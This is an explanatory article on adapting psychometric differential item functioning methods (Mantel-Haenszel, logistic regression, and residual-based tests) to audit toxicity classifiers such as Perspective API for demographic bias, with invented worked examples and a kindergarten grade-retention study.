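# Using differential item functioning to detect demographic bias in toxicity classifiers

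## Differential item functioning and toxicity classifiers

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same level of the tested ability tend to answer it differently depending on their group. For example, a spelling question shows DIF if boys and girls of equal spelling skill get it right at different rates. Testing companies screen their questions for DIF, and researchers use the same statistics on questionnaires about symptoms, attitudes and behaviour, as Wallin and Huang describe in their review of the methods, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026).

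A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how abusive a written comment is. Publishers and platforms use these estimates to hold back or reject comments when there are too many for human moderators to read. Researchers have repeatedly found that such programs handle some demographic groups worse than others. Test makers developed differential item functioning (DIF) analysis in response to a similar complaint about exam questions. It is an open question whether DIF analysis also works for classifiers, mainly because comments have no equivalent of the total exam score, which is usually used to match test takers of similar ability.

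### How test makers use DIF

An item is a single question on a test, and an examinee is a person who answers it. The latent trait, written θ (theta), is the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure, which testers can't observe directly and have to infer from answers. The focal group is the group they suspect is at a disadvantage, and the reference group is the group they compare it with. According to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), the focal group at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, has generally been African American, Asian American, Hispanic American, Native American or female examinees, and the reference group White or male examinees.

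Write X = 1 for a correct answer and G for the examinee's group. An item shows DIF between groups g and g′ when, at some level of θ,

P(X = 1 | θ, G = g) ≠ P(X = 1 | θ, G = g′).

The vertical bar means "given", so the two sides are the chances of a correct answer for two people with the same θ, one from each group. The item shows DIF if those chances differ.

Zieky's example shows the difference between impact, DIF and bias, which people often confuse. Suppose that 80 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men taking a licensing exam for nurses correctly answer a question about breast cancer. That gap is impact, the difference in outcomes between groups before any matching. It may exist only because the women who took the exam that year knew more about nursing. If women still do better than men who know as much about nursing, the question shows DIF. The same statistics could come from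 a biased or an unbiased question, because bias depends on what the exam is for. Zieky considers the question fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but thinks it might be unfair on a test of general knowledge for people with no nursing training.

For this reason, a DIF result at ETS starts a review. If the result comes in after people have taken the test, several reviewers who did not work on it examine the questions with the largest differences, and people from outside ETS join the sessions. ETS removes a question from the scoring if the reviewers judge it possibly unfair. Columbia Public Health's guide *Differential Item Functioning* distinguishes benign DIF, which reflects a real difference between groups in how the trait appears, from adverse DIF, which comes from a fault in the measurement. It adds that no unambiguous quantitative method tells them apart. The name also reflects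 some of this caution. Researchers used to speak of "item bias", and Zumbo recounts that, in a highly politicized climate, many of them switched to "differential item functioning", which only describes a statistical pattern.

Since nobody can observe θ, testers match members of the two groups on a stand-in for it, called the matching variable, before comparing their outcomes. The matching variable is usually the total score on the test. Zieky defends that choice by arguing that test makers design the score to measure the relevant skill, check its reliability, and obtain it under similar conditions for everyone. The total score is still an imperfect stand-in. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions, two people with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps badly matched on geometry, so a fair geometry question can show DIF.

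Matching on total score is also circular, because the score includes the questions being tested for DIF. ETS partly addresses this by running a preliminary analysis, dropping the questions with high DIF values from the score, and matching again on the rest. That helps when a few questions are bad, but Briggs points out in *Differential Item Functioning* that if every question is biased against the focal group, no matching variable taken from inside the test can reveal it.

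DIF can be uniform or nonuniform, depending on how the two groups' odds compare, where odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In uniform DIF, the ratio between the groups' odds is the same at every level of the matching variable. If the reference group's odds are always double the focal group's, for example, weaker examinees could answer correctly 67 percent of the time in the reference group and 50 percent in the focal group, and stronger ones 89 and 80 percent. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the odds ratio stays at two. In nonuniform DIF, the ratio changes with the level. Convoluted English in a question, for example, might make it harder for weaker examinees who learned the language late but make no difference to the strongest. Wallin and Huang write the group difference in log odds at level θ as δ + γθ, so DIF is uniform when γ is zero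 and δ is not, and nonuniform whenever γ is not zero. In nonuniform DIF, the advantage may pass from one group to the other, or it may only grow or shrink.

### From a comment to a flag

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and count 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day will be December 31, 2026. Large language models that follow a written instruction now do some of the same work, but Perspective is still the easiest system on which to see the steps because so much research describes it.

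When a website sends the comment "I am a gay man" to Perspective, it gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective scores only the text, without information about who wrote it or what the writer was replying to. The website then compares the score with a threshold it has chosen. For example, the Coral Project's comment plugin, *talk plugin toxic comments*, has a default threshold of 0.8 and rejects any comment that scores higher. In this section, a "flag" is the decision that a comment is toxic because its score has passed the threshold.

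Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, sentences like this one scored as toxic merely because they named an identity. If this comment scored 0.85, the default setting would reject it, but a site with a threshold of 0.9 would publish it. Whether a comment is flagged therefore depends on the website's threshold as well as the classifier, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often set thresholds ad hoc and without reporting them. The score also has no natural unit. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of readers would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one at 0.4.

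The scores come from human judgments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers, here called raters, labeled a collection of 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released. Each rater chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" for a comment, and the average of several raters' answers became its label. A copy of comments from this collection that a user posted online as *toxicy probability* has labels such as 0.166667, which one toxic vote among six raters would give.

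Developers then use the labels to train and test the classifier. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores come close to the labels on a large set of examples. In testing, the developers compare its scores with the labels on comments that they kept out of training. If the raters share a prejudice, the classifier can learn it in training and then score well in testing for reproducing it. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable labels and that this assumption does not always hold. Language models can skip the training step, but the problem remains because, as Wang and Song (2026) observe in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, researchers still usually validate them by their agreement with human labels.

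Bias can also enter the data before anyone rates it. Harmful posts make up at most about 3 percent of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so people who build datasets often search for keywords that tend to turn up abuse. This can make particular words more strongly associated with toxicity in the data than they are in ordinary use. A similar association explains the comment about the gay man. *Pinpointing the Bias*, Google's account of what went wrong with Perspective, reports that a second audit of the training data found that most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, and the classifier had learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity.

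### Three groups around one comment

A complaint that a classifier is biased against a group can mean at least three things, because the group may be the people who write the comments, the people the comments mention or attack, or the people who rate them.

The author group is the demographic group of the person who wrote the comment. A typical claim about author groups is that classifiers flag African American English too often, which Wang and Song list among the established findings. Testing such a claim requires knowing each author's group or guessing it from the writing.

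The target group is the group that the comment mentions or attacks. In their own experiment on target groups, Wang and Song gave four language models hateful sentences that were identical except for the group named. Two of the models missed the hatefulness noticeably more often when the sentence was about women. This test doesn't require knowing who wrote the sentences. Flagging too few of them leaves women with less protection, whereas the excess flags in the African American English case restrict speakers' ability to express themselves.

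The rater group is the demographic group of the person who labels the comment. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. The rater's group can also interact with the group a comment targets. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues found that, at the same estimated level of hatefulness, annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial identity. This is a DIF finding, but about human annotators rather than a classifier.

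The sentence "I am a gay man" refers to gay men, and its author is presumably one, so it is easy to confuse the target group with the author's group. In the Jigsaw data, raters marked which identities 450,000 of the comments referred to. These labels describe the target group. An audit that uses them can show how Perspective scores comments about gay people but not how it scores comments by gay people, which arguably matters more to a gay man whose comment was removed. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented the demographics of the raters whose labels trained Perspective.

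### The missing total score

Impact is easy to find in content moderation. In the Jigsaw collection, 8 percent of all comments are labeled toxic, compared with 28 percent of those that mention homosexual people. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would flag comments mentioning homosexual people about three and a half times as often as comments overall. People may attack gay men and lesbians online more than they attack others, raters may be too quick to label comments that mention them toxic, or both. We cannot tell which from the flag rates alone, for the same reason that we could not from the pass rates on the breast cancer question.

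Computer scientists have their own criteria for this situation, and three are standard:

- Independence: the classifier flags the same share of comments in every group.
- Separation, also called equalized odds: the true positive rate (the share of toxic comments flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of non-toxic comments flagged) are each equal across groups.
- Sufficiency: among comments that received the same decision, the same share is truly toxic in every group.

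Of these, separation is closest to the absence of DIF, since both compare comments matched on toxicity. But separation matches them on a binary label, toxic or not, whereas θ is continuous, and it takes that label as given.

To apply DIF to a classifier, one would treat the comment as the examinee, the flag as the answer, and toxicity as the latent trait. The analysis would then test whether equally toxic comments are flagged at different rates depending on the group. When one question on a 60-question exam is tested for DIF, answers to the other 59 help match examinees of equal ability. A comment has only one score from the classifier, and that score is useless for matching because the flag depends only on whether the score passes a threshold. Two comments with the same score on the same website always get the same decision, so matching on the score would show no DIF however biased the classifier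 was. The human label is the obvious substitute, but it may contain the same bias that the audit is meant to detect.

There are three views on what to do about this. One is that an auditor can match on any attribute that justifies treating cases differently, a "fair attribute", provided that somebody has argued for it. Another is that auditors must first place comments on a scale built for the purpose, using a statistical model called a Rasch model to separate how hateful a comment is from how severe its raters are. The third is that auditors should compare error rates between groups, and swap one group's name for another in otherwise identical sentences to see whether the output changes, instead of using DIF. Proponents of these views have rarely addressed one another, and much of their work is about problems other than toxicity classifiers.

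As of early December 2026, a search found no study that has run either of the two classic DIF procedures, Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression, on a toxicity classifier. Wang and Song study a similar question, whether a classifier applies the same concept of hate speech to every target group, but they test it by word substitution. The closest study in method is *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which applies Mantel-Haenszel to HarmBench, a collection of prompts for testing the safety of AI models, with the prompts as items and the AI models as examinees. It sorts the models into three bands of ability and tests, within each band, whether one group of models passes a given item more often than another. The groups are models from different developers or with different types of access, so the study does not test for demographic bias. Each model has also answered many prompts, which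 gives it an ability score that a comment lacks.

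## How the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression procedures would be run on a classifier

To run either procedure on a classifier, an auditor needs to know whether the classifier flagged each comment, which group the comment belongs to, and its value on the matching variable. If the auditor accepts the average toxicity rating from human raters as the matching variable, despite the doubts about it, both procedures work much as they do on an exam question. Suk and Han (2023) adapt both procedures to algorithmic decisions in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, replacing the test score with a justified "fair attribute."

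### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease, where researchers often need to compare patients with healthy people of the same age or habits. *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1988) adapted it to test questions. The tester divides examinees into bands, or strata, by total score, compares the two groups' answers to a question within each band, and pools the comparisons into one number.

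With a classifier, the bands are ranges of human-rated toxicity, and the auditor fills in a table of four counts for each band:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reference comments | r₀ | r₁ |
| Focal comments | f₀ | f₁ |

On an exam, the left-hand column would hold the correct answers. Here it holds the comments that were not flagged, because a comment's author wants that outcome. If the audit were about hateful comments that target a group, the harm would be a missed comment, and the auditor would have to read every result below with the opposite sign.

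The odds ratio in one band is r₀f₁ ÷ r₁f₀. This is the reference group's odds of escaping a flag divided by the focal group's, which comes to the same number as the focal group's odds of being flagged divided by the reference group's. The Mantel-Haenszel common odds ratio, α (alpha), combines the bands:

α = Σ(r₀f₁ / N) ÷ Σ(r₁f₀ / N)

Here N is the number of comments in the band and Σ is the sum over all bands. If α is 1, matched comments from the two groups have the same odds of a flag on average. If it is above 1, focal comments have higher odds. The formula is a weighted average of the odds ratios in each band, and small bands get little weight. A band with comments from only one group gets no weight, so its comments don't affect the result.

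The following numbers are invented. An auditor has 1,000 comments by reference authors and 400 by focal authors, and sorts them into three bands.

| Human-rated toxicity | Reference comments flagged | Focal comments flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2.11 |
| Middle | 60 of 150 (40%) | 87 of 150 (58%) | 2.07 |
| High | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 2.25 |
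| All comments | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 3.77 |

In the low band, 760 reference comments were not flagged and 20 focal comments were, so the band adds 760 × 20 / 1,000 = 15.2 to the numerator. The 40 flagged reference comments and 180 unflagged focal comments add 40 × 180 / 1,000 = 7.2 to the denominator. The middle band adds 26.1 to the numerator and 12.6 to the denominator, and the high band adds 4.5 and 2.0. α is therefore 45.8 / 21.8, or about 2.1.

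The crude odds ratio of 3.8, in the bottom row, measures impact. It falls to 2.1 after matching because raters judged the focal comments more toxic overall, placing half of them in the low band, compared with 80 percent of the reference comments. Even an unbiased classifier would therefore have flagged a larger share of the focal comments. The drop doesn't measure how much of the gap toxicity explains, because odds ratios can't be split up that way. If the focal comments had the reference group's mix of low, middle and high toxicity but kept their own flag rates within each band, the classifier would flag 21 percent of them instead of 38. That is still 7 points more than the reference group's 14 percent.

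The odds ratio is also nearly the same in all three bands, which is the pattern of uniform DIF, but the harm is concentrated in the middle band. The classifier flagged 152 focal comments, 42 more than it would have at the reference group's rates, and 27 of those 42 were in the middle band. The classifier's decisions are least settled for comments of middling toxicity, so the same odds ratio changes more decisions there.

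To check whether chance could have produced the gap, the auditor computes a chi-square statistic:

χ² = (|Σr₀ − ΣE(r₀)| − 0.5)² ÷ ΣVar(r₀)

E(r₀) is the number of reference comments that would go unflagged if the classifier treated both groups in the band alike. In the low band, 940 of the 1,000 comments went unflagged, so we would expect 752 of the 800 reference comments to go unflagged, and 760 did. Over all three bands, the expected number is 836 and the actual number is 860. The variance, Var(r₀), measures how much the count would vary by chance. In each band it is the product of the table's two row totals and two column totals, divided by N²(N − 1), and the three bands together give 31.1. The test statistic is therefore (24 − 0.5)² / 31.1 = 17.8. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

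### The delta scale and the three ETS classes

A significant result can still be trivial, so ETS also grades the size of the difference. It first converts α to delta, the scale on which it expresses the difficulty of questions:

delta = −2.35 × ln α

The natural logarithm, ln, puts "no DIF" at zero, and the minus sign makes negative values indicate a disadvantage for the focal group. In the invented example, delta is −2.35 × 0.742, or about −1.7.

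ETS then assigns one of three classes. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* lists the rules in log odds, and they come to the following in delta units, ignoring the sign:

- C, moderate to large: delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0.
- B, slight to moderate: delta is at least 1.0 and significantly different from zero, but does not meet the rule for C.
- A, negligible: everything else.

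A delta of 1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and a delta of 1.5 to about 1.9. Class C has two conditions because an estimate from a small sample can exceed 1.5 by chance.

The example is close to the boundary between classes B and C. Its delta of 1.74 meets the first condition. The standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.41, so the estimate is 1.82 standard errors above 1.0. This exceeds the 1.645 required by a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so the classifier is in class C. But the same article also gives a shorthand version of the rule that requires two standard errors, which puts the classifier in class B. With ten times as many comments in the same proportions, the standard error would shrink to 0.13 and both versions would give C.

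A rating below C doesn't rule out substantial DIF. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. Part of the reason is that if the true delta is exactly 1.5, the estimate will fall below 1.5 about half the time, however large the sample.

### Logistic regression

The second procedure replaces the separate tables with an equation for the probability P that the classifier flags a comment:

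logit P = β₀ + β₁·match + β₂·group + β₃·match×group

Logit P is the natural log of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). "Match" is the comment's human toxicity rating, and "group" is 1 for a focal comment and 0 for a reference comment. β₁ is the rise in the log odds of a flag with each point of rated toxicity. β₂ is the extra log odds for focal comments when the match is zero, and β₃ is the change in that extra amount with each point. If β₃ is zero, the focal group's odds are e^β₂ times the reference group's at every toxicity rating.

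To test for DIF, the auditor fits the equation three times. The first version has only the match, the second adds the group, and the third adds the product of the two. As Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets out, each comparison between versions is a different test:

- First against second: a test for uniform DIF, with one degree of freedom.
- Second against third: a test for nonuniform DIF, also with one degree of freedom.
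- First against third: a test for DIF of either kind, with two degrees of freedom.

A degree of freedom here is one added coefficient. The statistic has to exceed 3.84 for one added coefficient and 5.99 for two.

Swaminathan and Rogers, who introduced the procedure in 1990, made the third comparison with a Wald test, which divides the estimated coefficients by their uncertainty. Paek compared the Wald test with the likelihood-ratio test and the score test in simulations of a 41-question exam with 100 to 500 examinees per group. The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the larger model fits the data, and the score test requires fitting only the smaller model. The differences were small, but both alternatives consistently did better than the Wald test, and tests for one kind of DIF did better than the general test. Paek also cites an older finding that the Wald statistic can shrink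 when the true effect becomes very large. This could hide gross bias in an audit, so the likelihood-ratio test is the safer choice.

On the invented comments, with each band entered as a separate category, β₂ is about 0.74. This corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.74 = 2.1, which agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel estimate. The likelihood-ratio statistic for adding the group is 18.0, close to the Mantel-Haenszel 17.8, and allowing the group difference to vary by band improves the fit by only 0.02. The two methods agree because, as Paek explains, the Mantel-Haenszel test is almost identical to a score test in a logistic regression where every band has its own starting level.

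The usual form of the equation is more restrictive because it assumes that the log odds of a flag rise linearly with the match. If the auditor codes the three bands as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a line, the estimated odds ratio becomes 2.2. The estimate changes because the log odds rise more steeply from low to middle than from middle to high. The change is small here, but an auditor with a finer rating scale should check whether the relationship is linear before trusting β₂ or β₃.

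The main advantage of logistic regression is its test for nonuniform DIF. In a second invented case, each of two bands contains 100 comments per group. The classifier flags 20 reference comments and 40 focal comments in the low band, and 80 reference comments and 60 focal comments in the high band. If the groups are the people the comments mention, the classifier suppresses twice as many mild comments about the focal group and misses twice as many toxic ones. But the odds ratios are 2.67 and 1/2.67, which cancel, so the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1. Logistic regression detects the problem, with β₃ more than four standard errors from zero.

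Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, found the same pattern in simulated exams. Logistic regression detected nonuniform DIF better than Mantel-Haenszel did, and uniform DIF equally well. The logistic-regression statistic followed its expected distribution under nearly all conditions, but not for questions that were both very difficult and highly discriminating, meaning that the chance of a correct answer rises steeply with ability. The equivalent for a classifier would be a threshold that few comments reach, combined with scores that closely follow the human ratings. An auditor in that position could estimate the null distribution directly by repeatedly shuffling the group labels within narrow toxicity bands and recomputing the statistic.

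### R-squared and its cut-offs

Researchers who use logistic regression usually judge the size of DIF by ΔR², the increase in R-squared from adding the group terms to a model that already includes the matching variable. R-squared here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better the model predicts the flags than the overall flag rate does.

Two sets of R-squared cut-offs are common. Zumbo and Thomas proposed calling DIF negligible below 0.13, moderate from 0.13 to 0.26, and large above that. Jodoin and Gierl later proposed much lower boundaries, 0.035 and 0.070. Both schemes also require a significant test result. Adding the R-squared criterion can remove most of the significant findings. In *DIF binary example detailed*, a worked example with 38 questionnaire items, five items show significant gender DIF at the 5 percent level (about two would by chance alone), but only one also meets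 the R-squared criterion.

In the three-band example, R-squared rises by 0.014, from 0.453 to 0.467. This increase is negligible by either set of cut-offs, although the ETS rules place the same classifier on the border between B and C. The measures disagree because the toxicity band already predicts most flags fairly well, so knowing the author's group can add little to the prediction even when the odds of a flag are doubled for the focal group. The increase in R-squared also depends on the size of the focal group. If focal authors wrote only one comment in a thousand, adding their group could hardly improve the prediction for the whole collection, however biased the classifier was against them.

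For an audit of minority groups, that is a serious defect, and the odds ratio is the better measure. Logistic regression can also provide it. *Binary Logistic Regression Analysis for Detecting Differential Item Functioning* examines a delta log odds ratio alongside R-squared. Multiplying β₂, as defined above, by −2.35 puts it on the ETS delta scale, and in the example the result is again −1.7. If β₃ is not zero, however, a single delta is not enough, and the auditor has to report the odds ratio at several levels of toxicity.

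### Purifying the match

Purification, which ETS calls refinement, means dropping questions with high DIF from the matching score and matching again on the rest. After the first removal, the tester uses the new score to retest all the questions, including the removed ones. In the iterative version, the tester repeats this until the list of removed questions stops changing. French, in *Iterative purification and effect size use with logistic regression for DIF detection*, notes that unpurified scores have led to wrong DIF results with many methods.

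Zwick's review found that refinement improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced, with some questions favouring each group. Balanced biases roughly cancel in the total, so refinement has less to correct, and removing questions probably reduces precision somewhat. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) also reject the common assumption that refinement always makes the results more accurate, in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*. Zwick recommends refining if nothing is known about the likely pattern.

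An auditor can purify the matching variable only if it has several parts. If raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it is insulting and whether it calls for violence, the auditor could test each question for DIF between focal and reference comments, drop those that show it, and match on the sum of the rest. A rater who dislikes a group would probably rate comments by or about it as more toxic on many of the questions. Purification helps when DIF runs in one direction like this, unless the prejudice affects all ten questions and leaves none to match on. With a single toxicity rating per rater, as in the Jigsaw data, there are no questions to drop. The auditor could try dropping biased raters instead, but would need enough ratings from each rater to distinguish bias from chance.

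### What changes with a classifier

An exam question has one correct answer, fixed in advance, but whether a comment is flagged depends partly on the threshold a website chooses. The same classifier can therefore show DIF on one site and none on another. If mentioning a certain group adds 0.2 to the scores of polite comments and nothing to those of abusive ones, polite comments that would otherwise score 0.4 score 0.6. An audit would find DIF on a site with a threshold of 0.5, which would flag those comments, but not on a site with a threshold of 0.8, which would publish them. An auditor who examines one website should use that site's threshold. For a classifier that many sites use, the auditor should repeat the analysis over the range of thresholds those sites choose and report how α varies.

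The threshold also discards information. Comments that score 0.81 and 0.99 are both flagged, and comments that score 0.02 and 0.79 are both left unflagged. The auditor can avoid this by using the score itself as the outcome in the regression, usually after a logit transformation because scores are bounded by 0 and 1. A group difference of the kind just described would then show up regardless of the threshold, but a difference in scores may never change what happens to a comment. Some sites publish low-scoring comments, send the next band to a moderator and reject the rest. The auditor can model those three outcomes as an ordered response, which is a compromise between using the score and using a single threshold. *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) treats logistic regression as a single framework for binary and ordered responses.

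Probability also means something different for a classifier than for an examinee. An examinee may guess, misread a question or have a bad day, so a 60 percent chance of a correct answer can describe one person. A classifier with fixed parameters gives the same text the same score every time, so at a given threshold it either always flags a comment or never does. If it flags 58 percent of the focal comments in the middle band, that figure describes the mix of comments in the band. The 5 percent significance level then accounts only for chance in which comments and human ratings ended up in the sample. If the auditor has every comment posted on a site last year, the test has no sampling of comments to account for, unless the aim is to generalize to next year's comments. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same comment, so its results have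 some of the randomness of an examinee's.

Comments are often not independent. One person may post the same slogan fifty times, and the classifier will treat all fifty alike. The chi-square formula counts them as fifty independent observations, though they are closer to one. An auditor can remove duplicates, or estimate the standard error by randomly sampling comments in groups, by author or discussion, instead of one at a time.

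The largest practical difference from exam data is probably the number of observations. Paek's simulated exams had at most 500 people per group, whereas the Jigsaw collection has 450,000 comments with identity labels. With that many comments in the same proportions as the three-band example, the standard error of ln α would be about 0.01, and an odds ratio of 1.02 (a delta of −0.05, far inside class A) would be statistically significant. Almost any real classifier will show statistically significant DIF at this scale, so the auditor has to use the size of the odds ratio and the number of extra flags to separate serious DIF from trivial DIF. Uncertainty still matters for small groups, because even a group with a few hundred comments may have only a handful in the highest toxicity band.

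*Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* (2009) reports that both procedures flag DIF too often when the groups have very different average scores, the test is short and the sample is large. People matched on an imprecise score can still differ in true ability. That difference can show up as DIF, and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. An audit of a toxicity classifier could easily meet all three conditions, and a single toxicity rating amounts to a one-question test.

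## The view that matching on a fair attribute is enough

Proponents of matching on a fair attribute think an auditor of an algorithm does not need an equivalent of a total exam score. Schools, lenders and websites already have rules about which factors should determine a decision, such as test results, income or the content of a comment. The auditor can match cases on those factors and then check whether the algorithm still treats the groups differently.

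The best argument for this view is that it addresses the complaint people actually make about moderation, that comments equally deserving of removal get different treatment. Matching on a fair attribute requires no theory of a latent trait, and the standard DIF tests work with little change. It can also avoid the circularity of matching on a total score. If the attribute comes from outside the algorithm, the algorithm's bias can't contaminate the match, although the attribute may itself be biased.

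### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han define their version of DIF with three variables. D is the algorithm's decision, G is the group, and W is the fair attribute, a set of variables that are valid grounds for the decision. W has to be a function of the unprotected features of a case, so it can't include race or gender. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if, for some groups g and g′,

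P(D = 1 | W, G = g) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = g′).

This is the definition of DIF with a decision in place of the answer and W in place of θ. Unlike θ, W may be directly observable and may consist of several variables.

Computer scientists had already defined conditional statistical parity, which requires equal decision rates across groups among cases with the same "legitimate" risk factors. If those factors are the same as W, an algorithm satisfies this criterion exactly when it has no DAF. Suk and Han take statistical procedures from testing, along with the distinction between uniform and nonuniform differences. They call uniform DAF a static disparity and nonuniform DAF a dynamic one.

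The distinction affects how developers can fix the classifier. If it flags one group's comments too often at every level of toxicity, a higher threshold for that group would shrink the gap. If it flags too many of the group's mild comments and too few of its severe ones, a higher threshold would spare some mild comments but let through even more of the severe ones, so developers would have to change the classifier itself. Suk and Han are wary of separate thresholds even in the first case, because people may see them as unfair and because the decision would depend openly on group membership.

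### The residual-based test

In addition to the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression tests, Suk and Han adapt a newer DIF method that works with residuals, the differences between actual and predicted decisions. It has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict the decision from W alone, without the group. Suk and Han use a "super learner", which combines the predictions of several models, by default a generalized linear model, a random forest and a neural network.
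2. Subtract each prediction from the actual decision. If the predicted chance of a flag is 0.06, a flagged comment has a residual of 0.94 and an unflagged one has a residual of −0.06.
3. Compare the two groups' average residuals. This detects uniform DAF.
4. Compare their average squared residuals. This is meant to detect nonuniform DAF.
5. Combine both comparisons in a chi-square test with two degrees of freedom, which is meant to detect either kind.

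The invented three-band example from the previous section shows what the third step measures. Suppose the model predicts the overall flag rate in each band, which is 6, 49 and 85 percent. The 400 focal comments then receive 24 more flags than predicted, and the 1,000 reference comments receive 24 fewer. The average residuals are therefore 0.060 and −0.024, a difference of 0.084. The Mantel-Haenszel test used the same surplus of 24 flags.

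Squaring the residuals helps when the differences cancel. In the two-band example, where the Mantel-Haenszel ratio was exactly 1, the average residual is zero in both groups. But the average squared residual is 0.25 for the focal group and 0.17 for the reference group, because the classifier's decisions went against the prediction more often on focal comments.

The test on squared residuals can also detect nonuniform DAF when the DAF is uniform. At a given value of W, the groups' average squared residuals differ by the gap in their flag rates times (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted chance of a flag. Most websites flag only a small share of comments, so p is usually well below one half, and a group that the classifier flags too often at every level of W will also have larger squared residuals. In Suk and Han's simulation, this error occurred in about 9 to 10 percent of samples, compared with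 5 percent for a well-behaved test. An auditor should therefore plot the flag rates against W before deciding which kind of DAF is present.

That simulation had 1,000 cases in each group. Where there was DAF, the coefficients corresponded to an odds ratio of about 1.5. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 samples in which each test found a difference. The results are for a continuous W and, for the last two methods, the test for either kind of DAF.

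| Simulated DAF | Decision rates, unmatched | Mantel-Haenszel | Logistic regression | Residual-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Uniform | 94.5 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Nonuniform, cancelling | 4.1 | 4.8 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| Nonuniform, not cancelling | 88.9 | 93.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

In the third row, the two groups have equal overall decision rates, so an auditor who compared only those rates would miss the disparity. The residual-based test never does better than logistic regression here, but Suk and Han generated the data from a logistic model, so logistic regression had the right equation. The residual-based test should be more useful when that equation is wrong, a case the simulation doesn't cover. The simulation also makes matching easier than it often is with real comments, where groups often have different distributions of W. The unmatched comparison raised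 few false alarms when there was no DAF, which suggests that the simulated groups had nearly the same distribution.

### The grade-retention study

Suk and Han tried the method on an algorithm for deciding which children should repeat kindergarten. Using data on 11,532 American pupils from a national study that began in 1998, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from 60 covariates whether a pupil had repeated the year. The covariates included gender, race, ethnicity, poverty, the mother's education and teachers' ratings of the child's self-control. The fair attribute was a single factor score summarizing tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge, each taken in the autumn and the spring.

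The random forest gave each pupil a probability, which Suk and Han turned into a decision at each of six thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50. Statistical parity, another name for independence, failed at every threshold for all four protected variables. DAF was less widespread. For gender, race and ethnicity, all three methods found it at thresholds up to 0.40, and both logistic regression and the residual-based test classified it as nonuniform.

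Poverty was an exception to the general pattern in both the logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel tests. Logistic regression found no DAF for poverty at any threshold, so an auditor who ran only that test would have cleared the algorithm on poverty. The residual-based test, however, detected nonuniform DAF at thresholds below 0.40. Suk and Han think differences in statistical power may partly explain the disagreement.

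Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for DAF at lower thresholds. Few kindergarten pupils repeat the year, so a high threshold leaves few retention decisions to compare, and a real disparity can easily fail to reach significance. The curves plotted at 0.45 lie close together, but those for race and poverty still separate somewhat among pupils with the lowest scores. A website could likewise appear to eliminate DAF in its toxicity classifier by raising the threshold until the classifier flags almost nothing.

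The result also depends on what counts as fair. Suk and Han say that schools hold pupils back for poor academic progress or developmental immaturity, but their W contains only test scores. If teachers rate boys as less mature than girls with the same scores, and the algorithm uses those ratings, the audit will count the resulting difference as DAF. Adding maturity to W might remove some of the DAF. An auditor can't use the statistics to decide whether to add it, because the choice depends on whether maturity is a good reason to repeat kindergarten and whether the ratings reflect prejudice.

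### Groups that overlap

An algorithm can treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, and still put Black women at a disadvantage. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends the framework to such cases. It defines interactive DAF as a disparity on one protected variable, such as gender, that changes with another, such as race, among cases with the same W. A logistic regression can test for it by adding terms for the combination of the two variables.

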